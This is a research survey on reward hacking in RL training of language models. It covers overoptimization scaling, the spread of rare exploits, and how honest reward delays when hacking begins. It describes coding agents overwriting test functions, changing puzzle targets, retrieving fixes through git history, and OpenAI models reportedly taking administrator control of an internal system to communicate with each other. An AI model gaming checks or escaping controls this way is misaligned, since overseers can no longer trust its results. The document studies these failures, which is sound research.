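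KL divergence may also be a less reliable guide than the results from two policy sizes suggested, since a KL limit that works for one model may fail for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied an objective that encourages varied output instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. Policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from the same family overoptimized severely at similar KL values.

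In the two policies that did not collapse, KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the step count, not to its square. Doubling the distance d would then take four times as many steps instead of twice as many. The step at which true reward peaks would depend on the training method even if the value of d at the peak were known exactly.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model during a run. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

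d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The peak then lies k times as far from the starting point and is k times as high, though this cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using eight random seeds for nearly every method. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but the improvement was not proportional to the number of rounds. For most methods the gains dwindled after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

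The first formula relating the amount of preference data to the highest true reward came in 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons (M from 600 to 300,000). The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. In the accompanying theory, the optimal KL divergence grows with log M, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 6.2. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so they don't show how many training steps pass before true reward starts to fall.

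### Best-of-n runs with other shapes

True reward does not always rise at first, even in experiments closely modeled on those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. For each of 1,000 prompts, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with gold scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs. Each dataset had a clean version and a version with 25% label noise, and they trained four proxies with different random seeds on each version.

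As n increased, true reward followed one of several courses:

- In some runs it rose and then fell.
- In others it fell as soon as selection began, so the best choice was not to use the proxy at all.
- In a few it fell or stayed flat at small and medium n and then rose sharply, which they call "reward grokking". Their examples come from noisy datasets of 20,000 and 80,000 pairs.

Label noise made hacking more pronounced. If each label is flipped at random with probability 0.25, it carries at most 0.19 bits of information about the gold preference instead of 1. By that measure, 80,000 noisy labels carry no more information than about 15,000 clean ones. The effect of noise also depends on which labels are wrong. In the noisy experiments of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 33.6% of labels were wrong, but the noise affected close comparisons most. The peak still grew with √(log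 M), although the fit was looser.

Khalaf and colleagues saw true reward rise and later fall more clearly when the proxy was trained on less data. They suggest that a proxy trained on little data can produce a misleading early gain, whereas the errors of a proxy trained on more data may show up at once. If so, fewer late falls with more data would not necessarily mean a safer proxy, because true reward in some of those runs would fall immediately instead. They show example curves but don't count how often each shape occurs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

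An invented case shows how a proxy can look useless and then recover. Let true reward be 1 for proxy ranks below 0.5 or above 0.99, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward of the selected response is then

0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Expected true reward starts at 0.51 at n = 1, drops to 0.07 at n = 6, and climbs to 0.87 at n = 200. The winner usually comes from the excellent top 1% of the ranking only when n is large. With small n, it usually comes from the bad remainder of the upper half. Someone who tested only values of n up to 16 would have abandoned this proxy.

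Where it applies, the theorem that true reward changes direction at most once allows all of these shapes, but the RL formula with a positive b allows only a rise followed by a fall. Fitting the formula to the early part of a run therefore assumes that true reward will rise before it falls, even though whether it will is one of the main questions. Best-of-n sampling has no training steps, so these experiments show which shapes are possible, but not how often they occur in RL or how long each phase lasts.

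### Hacking on individual prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide hacking that starts on a few prompts while the policy improves on most. Abahana looked for such cases in training runs of GPT-2-size models, using a learned reward model as the proxy and the sign-based classes described earlier. The data consist of 61 rows of checkpoint averages and 1,920 prompt-level transitions, each comparing the responses to one prompt at two successive checkpoints. PPO without a KL penalty had the highest share of hacking transitions, at 14.45% (37 of 256). In 3 of the 12 settings, the averages showed no hacking although some individual prompts did.

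These counts need a comparison with chance. The tolerance was practically zero, so almost any change in a score counted as a rise or a fall. In the PPO runs without a penalty, both scores changed in 120 transitions:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If both scores moved at random and independently, each cell would contain 30 transitions on average. The 37 hacking transitions are about 1.5 standard errors above that, and chance would produce a count at least this high nearly one time in ten. This comparison also overstates the evidence for hacking, because this setting had the highest share of hacking transitions and the same 64 prompts recur at every checkpoint. Since the judge's score fell slightly more often than it rose, the expected number of hacking transitions is closer to 34.

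Across all settings, both scores changed in 448 transitions. In 127 of these, the proxy rose and the judge's score fell, which counts as hacking; 112 would be expected by chance. The reverse, in which the proxy fell and the judge's score rose, was almost as common, at 122. The two scores may tend weakly to move in opposite directions, but there is little sign of a drift toward hacking in particular.

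The reference settings, which cover supervised and DPO models, give a rough idea of how noisy the judge was. Across their 512 transitions, the two scores never changed together, and exactly one changed in 94 transitions. Most likely, the responses were identical and the judge rated 18% of them differently the second time. Abahana used only one rating per response, so this noise is present in every other setting too.

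The same problem affects the three settings with supposedly hidden failures. In one, 12 of the 35 transitions in which both scores changed count as hacking, compared with about 9 expected by chance. In another, 19 of 68 do, compared with about 17 expected by chance. The third setting qualifies because of a single transition. These counts do not establish that averages hid failures on individual prompts here, although averages can do so.

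Some of the individual cases are convincing. When asked about tax software, one policy first named real products, but 200 training steps later it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't exist. Proxy reward rose, while one judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4. Large drops from both judges are much stronger evidence than a one-point change from one judge.

Noise could also explain part of the study's predictive success. A logistic model that used only measurements from before each transition predicted hacking with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's previous score had the largest coefficient, which was positive, and previous proxy reward had a negative coefficient. Regression to the mean would produce the same signs, since an unusually high judge score tends to fall at the next measurement and an unusually low proxy reward tends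 to rise. The test data also came from the same prompts and training runs as the data used to fit the model.

One can measure the false-positive rate directly by sampling two sets of responses from the same checkpoint, scoring both, and classifying the differences as if the model had been trained between them. Any hacking found this way is noise, and a real transition between checkpoints should show clearly more hacking than this.

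## How a rare exploit is discovered and spreads

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it, so a run starts with a search stage in which few or no rollouts in a batch contain the exploit. Once the exploit appears often enough for most updates to favor it, it spreads rapidly. It saturates when nearly every rollout uses it and the reward no longer distinguishes between rollouts.

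### Search, growth and saturation

GRPO strongly reinforces an exploit that only one rollout in a group finds. Suppose 16 rollouts answer the same prompt, one of them uses an exploit that earns 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The exploit's advantage is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94, and dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.24 raises it to 3.9. If eight of the 16 use the exploit, each has an advantage of only 0.5, or 1 after the division. If all 16 use it, every advantage is zero. A group in which no rollout uses the exploit provides no information about it, but updates that reinforce other behavior can still make the exploit more or less likely by accident.

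The clearest small-scale record of these stages comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of experiments by a company that runs RL training for customers. Its researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. They planted an exploit by adding a hidden keyword to the reward:

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward.

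The visible reward measures how well a response follows the prompt's instructions, such as using exactly five sentences. The hidden reward, weighted by w, is 1 if the response contains a chosen word that the prompt never asks for, and 0 otherwise. The share of responses that contain the word can be measured exactly without a judge, but it is not strictly a hack rate, because a response can include the word and still do the task well.

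When the hidden word was "silver", its share stayed near zero at first, then climbed to about one half over roughly 20 steps and soon approached 100%. A rise from 1% to 50% in 20 steps means the odds of using the word grow by about 26% per step, or double every three steps. Testing checkpoints 20 steps apart could therefore show almost no hacking at one checkpoint and mostly hacks at the next.

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups of rollouts. In every run where the model hacked the reward, this variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, the step at which the word's share passes 50% and stays above it. This is mostly because the variance of a yes-or-no reward, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, the same threshold that defines takeoff. The peak therefore gives no early warning. A developer who does not know about the exploit also cannot compute this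 variance, because doing so requires separating the exploit's reward from the rest.

### Starting frequency and delay

To see how rarity affects the delay, Prime Intellect asked the model for a story about an ancient forest, with no other instructions. Each run rewarded a different word. The third column below is the word's share before training multiplied by the batch size of 128.

| Word | Share before training | Expected uses per batch | Steps to 50% |
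|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100, so it probably needed only a few more steps.

At 0.2 expected uses per batch, about four batches in five contain no "Tuesday". The first use should still appear after five or six batches on average, so waiting for it explains only a small part of the 100-step delay. The rest is the time training needs to turn scattered uses into frequent ones, which depends heavily on luck. If the word's probability did not change, 20 batches would contain four uses on average, but one run could easily have two and another seven.

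The table compares these measurements with the three delay formulas from the earlier section on why true reward falls late. Each formula's time unit is unknown, so the table uses the value that makes the formula give 11 steps for "forgotten".

| Word | Measured | Plain policy gradient | GRPO-style normalization | Constant rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| midnight | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| ocean | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
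| copper | 45 | 218 | 62 | 26 |
| Tuesday | More than 100 | 431 | 88 | 29 |

The plain formula predicts delays several times too long. A constant rise in log-odds matches "midnight" but predicts far too short a delay for the rarer words. The GRPO-style formula comes closest overall, but its predicted delay is about 50% too long for "midnight" and too short for "Tuesday". This does not prove that training followed that formula. Using a different word to set the time unit would change every prediction.

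The starting frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 responses (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535), and 640 is exactly five batches of 128. Prime Intellect does not report these counts; they are inferred from the rounded percentages. If they are right, the figure for "Tuesday" rests on a single response, and its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The ranges are 0.04% to 1.1% for "copper" and 0.1% to 1.4% for "ocean". These ranges overlap too much to show which of the three words was rarest, let alone to test the exact shape of a formula below 1%.

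Prime Intellect concludes that above 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency shortens the delay by three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The nearly equal delays for "ocean" and "copper" fit that conclusion. But "Tuesday" has half the measured frequency of "copper" and more than twice its delay, so the curve gets steeper between those two.

Frequency may not fully explain the extra delay for rarer words. The researchers picked the words by trial and error to range from close to the forest theme to remote from it, so the rarer words also tend to fit the stories less well. "Copper" is an exception, since a story can easily mention a copper key, and rewarding it hardly affected other words. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The policy seems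 to have moved from atmospheric fairy tales toward adventures with specific details, where a day of the week is less out of place, and having to change the whole story may account for some of the extra delay.

The data support the claim that an exploit can spread even when it starts at a fraction of a percent of rollouts, but not the researchers' broader conclusion that rarity only slows an exploit's spread and never prevents it. A 100-step run with 128 rollouts per step has only 12,800 chances to find an exploit. If the exploit's probability stays at one in a million per rollout, it has about a 1.3% chance of appearing during the run.

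### A coding model that learned to replace its tests

A December 2025 experiment followed a rare exploit in a more realistic task. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming. The model could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. Deng and colleagues later built 31 training settings around the same kind of loophole.

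Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses hacked the tests or tried to. Each training step used 256 rollouts, so an early batch would contain about 0.23 such responses on average, close to the figure for "Tuesday". Hacking emerged after about 80 to 100 steps, which is also close to the "Tuesday" result. The match may be a coincidence, because the models, tasks and learning rates differ. Onset was also defined differently. Hacking "emerged" when it became visible in the curves, while the keyword experiment used a 50% threshold. The coding exploit also took more rollouts, roughly 20,000 to 26,000 compared with about 13,000 for "Tuesday".

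After 200 steps, the policy hacked about 79% of the time on separate test problems, averaged over three random seeds. In another 14% of responses, it wrote a correct program but still replaced the test function, so it tried to replace the tests in about 93% of responses overall. Training the same model without the loophole left the hack rate near zero, so the hacking came from the loophole rather than from RL on programming problems in general.

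Replacing the tests earns the reward whether or not the program works, so correct programs with replaced tests also reinforce the habit. A hack rate counts only the incorrect programs and therefore misses part of the exploit's spread. Near the end of some runs, correct programs with replaced tests became less common and incorrect ones became more common. Once the replaced tests guarantee a pass, the reward no longer favors a working program over a broken one, and nothing in training preserves the policy's ability to write working programs.

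### Exploits learned before RL starts

A policy can skip much of the search if its earlier training has already shown it the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues demonstrated this with their number puzzle. Of their eight off-the-shelf models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack through RL alone.

In one puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to reach 57 using 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it settled on an expression that equals 175 and changed the target in the solution file from 57 to 175. All the hacks the researchers identified in this model's final outputs changed the target. A model that already computes wrong answers can make them pass by changing only the target, which may explain how it could find the exploit without examples.

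The six models that had resisted hacking then went through an extra stage of fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter training data. But when o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for instance by making the test always return True. About 1.2% of the examples they kept, fewer than 200, were hacks.

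After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Hacking became common within 100 steps of RL in the susceptible models, and the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked between 80% and 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

A control experiment linked the outcome to those few examples. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again and repeated the same RL training, the hack rate stayed near zero for the whole run and true reward rose to about 0.78. The examples also determined which exploit the policy used. With the contaminated data, nearly all of this model's hacks disabled the test, as o4-mini's had, and almost none changed the target.

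Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B's hack rate approached 80% in every case, so the share of hacks affected only the timing. The two Qwen models also leveled off at lower hack rates with 5%, at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

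The share of hacks in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below a 20% hack rate after seeing nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples, but it reached about 80% after seeing 100 among 2,000. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which probably taught the model to earn the reward properly. A similar effect might explain why Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up hacking about 60% of the time after RL alone but leveled off near 19% when it was first fine-tuned on a dataset containing 5% hacks. Most examples in that dataset showed it how to solve the puzzle.

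Exploits can also pass from one generation of models to the next. Rogero reports that OpenAI trained a model with a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the trained model began to mention them more often. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on its outputs, and they picked up the habit without having to discover it themselves.

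### When the search fails

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a long attempt to produce hacking through RL that mostly failed. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker supplied the gold evaluation. The problem descriptions even contained hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

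The researchers tried many versions of RL on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the hyperparameters, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run that EleutherAI plotted, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the flawed checkers missed.

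The number of exploits may have made the search much harder. Suppose a batch of 256 rollouts divides evenly among 26 exploit types, and the policy tries the right exploit in 0.1% of its responses to each type of problem. Each type then gets about ten rollouts per batch, and its exploit appears about once in 100 batches. A single exploit that worked on every problem would appear about once in four batches if the policy tried it at the same rate. The policy has to find each exploit separately unless learning one makes the others more likely.

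EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models generalize poorly in this respect, and a later fine-tuning test supports this. The researchers trained several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were equally able to find new exploits when the prompt asked for them, each succeeding on about 35% of problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of problems, while Qwen3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

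Model family can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-4B learned to replace its tests within 100 steps in the LeetCode experiment, where the same exploit worked on every problem.

### Shortcuts that accompany good or bad answers

A shortcut can also spread because it tends to appear in responses that earn high scores for other reasons. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in their planted-bias runs. They took responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted a response as successful if its score without the judge's bonus was above 0.5. Then they computed an odds ratio:

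(odds of the shortcut among successful responses) / (odds of the shortcut among unsuccessful responses).

An odds ratio of 1 means that the shortcut is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses. If 10% of unsuccessful responses contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do. The onsets below use the joint criterion.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step |
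|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Reward hacking generally starts later when the odds ratio is lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut often appears in good responses, training reinforces it along with them. They think learning the task suppresses a shortcut that appears mostly in poor responses, until the bonus outweighs this effect.

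This evidence comes from six runs. Within each task, the order of the odds ratios matches the order of onset exactly, which would happen by chance once in 36 times if every order were equally likely. But the two tasks share some of the same biases, so they are not fully independent. The match does not hold across all six runs together, since the highest odds ratio belongs to the third-earliest onset. Four of the ratios are also fairly close to 1, which indicates little association. The strongest evidence is that self-praise, which was clearly more common in poor responses, came last on both tasks.

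The odds ratio does not account for how common a shortcut is, so differences in starting frequency could explain part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is why two of their eight settings, a friendly tone in instruction following and the three-part format in medical questions, never showed hacking. The comparison covers only the six runs with an onset, so it leaves out the two longest delays.

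Shortcuts usually spread quickly, even when onset came late. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses. To find out why, Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained model for each behavior 300 times. It succeeded 100% of the time with the chosen words, 99% with the friendly tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. A policy that often gets the format wrong misses the bonus each time, which would slow the format's spread. This explanation needs more tests, because only one bias was both hard to produce and slow to spread.

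### Evidence from laboratories' own training

Very few laboratories have published the rate of reward hacking at each step of training their own models. Most reports only describe the exploits. A typical example is *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across mixed tasks. It describes agents that copied the correct fix from a project's version history or from leftover build files. The developers saw this during early training and evaluation and removed the leaks, but the report gives no hack rate by step.

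Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes a side experiment on another company's model, Qwen3-32B, in which the training environment accidentally contained future versions of the software that the model had to repair. The report plots the number of commands that could reveal those versions, such as "git log --all", over the course of RL. The plot shows attempts to find the answer, but not how many succeeded or whether the model's real ability fell.

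The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) offers better evidence of late discovery. Alibaba's Qwen team trained an agent to fix bugs in real software and removed the known routes to the official fixes before training. In later stages of RL, the agent found new routes, either reconnecting the local project to GitHub, which hosts the original code, or downloading the code again with other commands. The team blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a keyword for network access, and then found practically no hacking when they read through the agent's work.

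The team plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, against RL steps with and without the block. Rogero reproduces these curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. The curves show benchmark scores rather than hack rates, so a hack-rate criterion for onset cannot be applied to them. The late exploits also appeared after the team had closed the easier routes, so the delay reflects the defenses as well as the time the agent needed to explore.

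Another Qwen paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), comes closest to publishing a laboratory's proxy and true reward curves together. The team trained an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on software tasks and tested it on three versions of SWE-bench. A monitor searched the record of each attempt for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. In the run without a penalty for shortcuts, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of passes without flagged shortcuts fell sharply late in training.

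At the end of that run, about 69% of attempts passed the tests, but only 40% passed without a flagged shortcut. When the team penalized flagged shortcuts during training, 61% of attempts passed, nearly all without a flagged shortcut. Comparing the two models by pass rate alone would therefore have favored the one that used more flagged shortcuts.

The shortcut-free pass rate is a strict stand-in for true reward because it counts a pass as a failure whenever the monitor flags the attempt, even if the model could have fixed the bug without a shortcut. The late fall in this rate therefore shows that the model relied more on shortcuts, not necessarily that it became worse at programming.

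In the same paper's tally of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on training tasks, only 4.3% retrieved an existing solution, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Calculated as in the planted-bias runs, the odds ratio between retrieval and passing is about 1.8, although success here means passing the tests rather than genuine quality. RL would be expected to amplify retrieval. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, but RL could still reinforce tampering because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. An agent may tamper mainly on tasks where its honest attempts nearly always fail, and tampering could then have a positive advantage on those tasks despite its low overall pass rate.

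*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) provides the clearest hack-rate curve from a final production run. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of the paper's two models. Before the run, a separate agent searched the training environments for exploits, and the developers repaired them until the agent could find no more. During training, a grader set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero. With these measures, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models.

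That curve cannot show how long an exploit would have taken to spread without these measures. Even a low percentage can mean many discoveries at this scale. Each step used about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would be 500 hacks per batch. An exploit as rare as "Tuesday" would appear about 40 times per batch instead of once in five batches. A long search stage in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence of how long the delay would be in a run of this size.

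Some evidence from production models measures the delay only in calendar time. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the activity caused a crash in early July 2026. It removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

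## How honest reward and training settings shift the onset

In Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, the hidden word "silver" took 38 training steps to appear in half of all responses in one run and 77 in another. Both runs used the same model, prompt and bonus for the word, and differed only in how the researchers scored the honest part of the task.

### When the honest task is too hard or too easy

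Prime Intellect kept the prompt's list of writing instructions and changed how following it translated into visible reward, the honest part of the score:

| Scoring of the instructions | Visible reward during training | Steps until 50% of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest instruction counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
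| Average over all instructions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven instructions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The researchers explain this as competition between the visible reward and the bonus. As long as responses differ in how well they follow the instructions, much of each update goes into following them better. If visible reward is stuck at 0 or already at 1, responses differ only in whether they contain the hidden word, so the bonus drives the whole update.

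The order of the five runs fits this account, but the smaller gaps may be noise, since the researchers report no repeated runs. In a separate experiment, a run with no system message took 64 steps. If it used the same scoring as the 58-step run, which seems likely, chance can shift the result by six steps, almost the whole gap between 51 and 58. The largest gap in the table, from 58 to 77, is between two settings that the account treats alike. Its direction is also the opposite of what the account would suggest, because visible reward had more room to rise in the 58-step run. The most reliable part of the result is the contrast between the unreachable task and the two improvable ones.

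Prime Intellect also added an instruction that no word may contain the letter "v", which made hacking easier even though "silver" violates it. The researchers think this happened because many ordinary words contain a "v", so the instruction kept visible reward low and left the bonus as the main way to improve. The penalty for using "silver" may also have been small. If ten instructions count equally and the bonus has weight w, breaking one instruction lowers the reward by (1 − w)/10 and the word adds w, so including it raises the total whenever w is above 1/11. If the response already contains "have" or "every", adding "silver" brings no further penalty.

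A system message telling the model not to write about metals also made the hack begin earlier, after 41 steps instead of 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and after 53 instead of 66 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not". Another message permitted the model to optimize for any scoring pattern. With that message, the smaller model hacked after 51 steps, but the larger one did not hack within 100 steps. Each condition was run only once, so that difference could be chance.

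### How honest reward weakens the push toward a hack

Prime Intellect describes each update as a small budget that different rewards compete for. This is almost literally true of the original form of GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so gives every group's advantages the same overall spread. The more the honest scores vary within a group, the smaller the exploit's share of that spread.

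Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 contains the hidden word, and its visible reward is average for the group. A short calculation gives its advantage after the division:

| Weight of the bonus | All visible rewards equal | Visible rewards with a standard deviation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Without the division, the advantage would be 0.19 for the larger weight and 0.02 for the smaller one, whether or not the visible rewards varied. This form of competition therefore depends on the division, but Prime Intellect does not report whether its runs used it.

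When visible rewards are equal, the weight of the side reward makes no difference. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed this with agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. Success earned 10 points, and a side reward for predicting the next observation added at most 0.1 per attempt. In groups where every attempt failed, differences in score came mainly from the side reward and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions.

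Wang's runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of about 7 to 9 and ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of agents trained without the side reward. Success earned much more reward than prediction, so total reward must have fallen too. By the definitions used earlier, this was a collapse rather than reward hacking, but it still shows that a tiny side reward can dominate training when the main task gives no signal.

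When a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, as when a policy can overwrite its tests, honest successes shrink a hack's advantage just as other hacks do. If every other rollout in the group succeeds, the advantage is zero. *POPE* (2026) describes how GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem when every rollout fails, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes the same effect on problems that a model already solves.

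Overwriting the tests gains nothing on a problem the model has already solved, while a separate bonus for "silver" still adds reward. The two runs with visible reward at 1.0 are therefore a poor guide to coding environments with a test-overwriting loophole. The run with an unreachable task is a better one, because a single hack's reward stands out most where honest attempts fail.

Honest success on one problem can also hold back hacks on another, because the same weights produce both answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a network of about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same planted answer. On problems where the checker rejected that answer, the answer scored below average, and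 the update made it less likely on other problems too.

In their simplified analysis, a wrong answer tends to gain on the correct one as long as the share of problems where it is accepted exceeds the policy's pass rate. That share is weighted toward problems where the policy often gives the answer. An exploit that works on half of the problems could spread while the pass rate is below about 50% and shrink once the pass rate is higher. In the experiment, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers before RL. After RL, they made up 2.5% if each worked on only one problem, and 16% on average if the same one worked on every problem, with a range of 2% to 56% across ten seeds. The experiment's results are final rates, so they don't show when reward hacking began.

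### Hacking that fades and returns

A hack rate can fall early in training and then climb much higher. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, and the models could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Both models went through the same phases with five random seeds:

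- From step 0 to about step 10, many rollouts replaced the test function. Most of the replacements contained checks that the model's own program failed, so they earned little.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, but seldom succeeded.
- After about step 25, they replaced the test function again, this time with code that simply printed a success message. Nearly all of Phi-4-mini's final programs were hacks, and so were 79% of Llama's.

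The early replacements may have been honest attempts at testing. In an example from step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to check whether two strings are one edit apart and added three tests. The last test wrongly asserted that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart. A programmer could easily make the same mistake, but under the labeling rules of Deng and colleagues it would count as an attempted hack, because the tests would reject a correct program.

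A hack rate that includes failed attempts could cross a threshold in the first few steps, long before hacking earns reward. Requiring two crossings in a row would not prevent this, since the early phase of failed attempts lasts about ten steps. Someone who began watching at step 10 could wrongly conclude that training was removing the behavior. Counting only successful hacks puts the onset after about step 25. Logging attempts and successes separately shows both the early attempts and when hacking starts to earn reward.

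The Qwen3-4B experiment in the previous section, from *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), used a similar loophole, the same learning rate and the same number of rollouts per step, but hacking took 80 to 100 steps to emerge. Qwen3-4B almost never replaced the tests before training, which may explain the longer delay, although the models differ in other ways.

Wong and colleagues also use a criterion under which a run has hacked once hacks outnumber correct rollouts in a training step. This onset depends by definition on how often the model succeeds honestly. Hacks must exceed 30% of rollouts when 30% are correct, but 11% is enough when only 10% are. Easier problems would therefore delay this onset even if the hack rate followed the same curve.

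### Does scarce honest reward cause the rebound?

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. Even after training without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 15.2% of separate LeetCode problems and Llama only 6.8%. Wu and Tang tested this explanation by changing how much reward the models could earn honestly.

They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it. This supports the explanation, but easier problems also differ in other ways, such as the length of the programs that solve them.

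A second test capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts per step. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier in both models. This is the most direct evidence that honest reward delays the onset, because the model, problems and loophole stayed the same across caps.

The cap could work in two ways. Having fewer correct rollouts in the update could give hacks more influence on it, and getting less practice at programming could make the policy's later honest attempts fail more often. The experiment does not separate these effects, and Wu and Tang do not report how many seeds they used for either test.

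### Order, rollouts and learning rate

The largest set of comparisons comes from the 325 training runs that Deng and colleagues collected for *SimHack*, their simulator for predicting onset. The runs cover 33 combinations of settings and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. All of them trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. The test-overwriting loophole accounts for 305 of the runs, so the findings below mostly concern one exploit. Onset here means t50.

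The onset came earlier when problems were presented from easy to hard than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hardest problems until later, when correct rollouts are scarce and compete little with a hack the policy has already found. With 16 problems per step, one pass through all 992 problems takes 62 steps, so the hardest would first appear near step 60. Part of the shift may come from the changing mix of problems in each batch rather than from a change in the policy.

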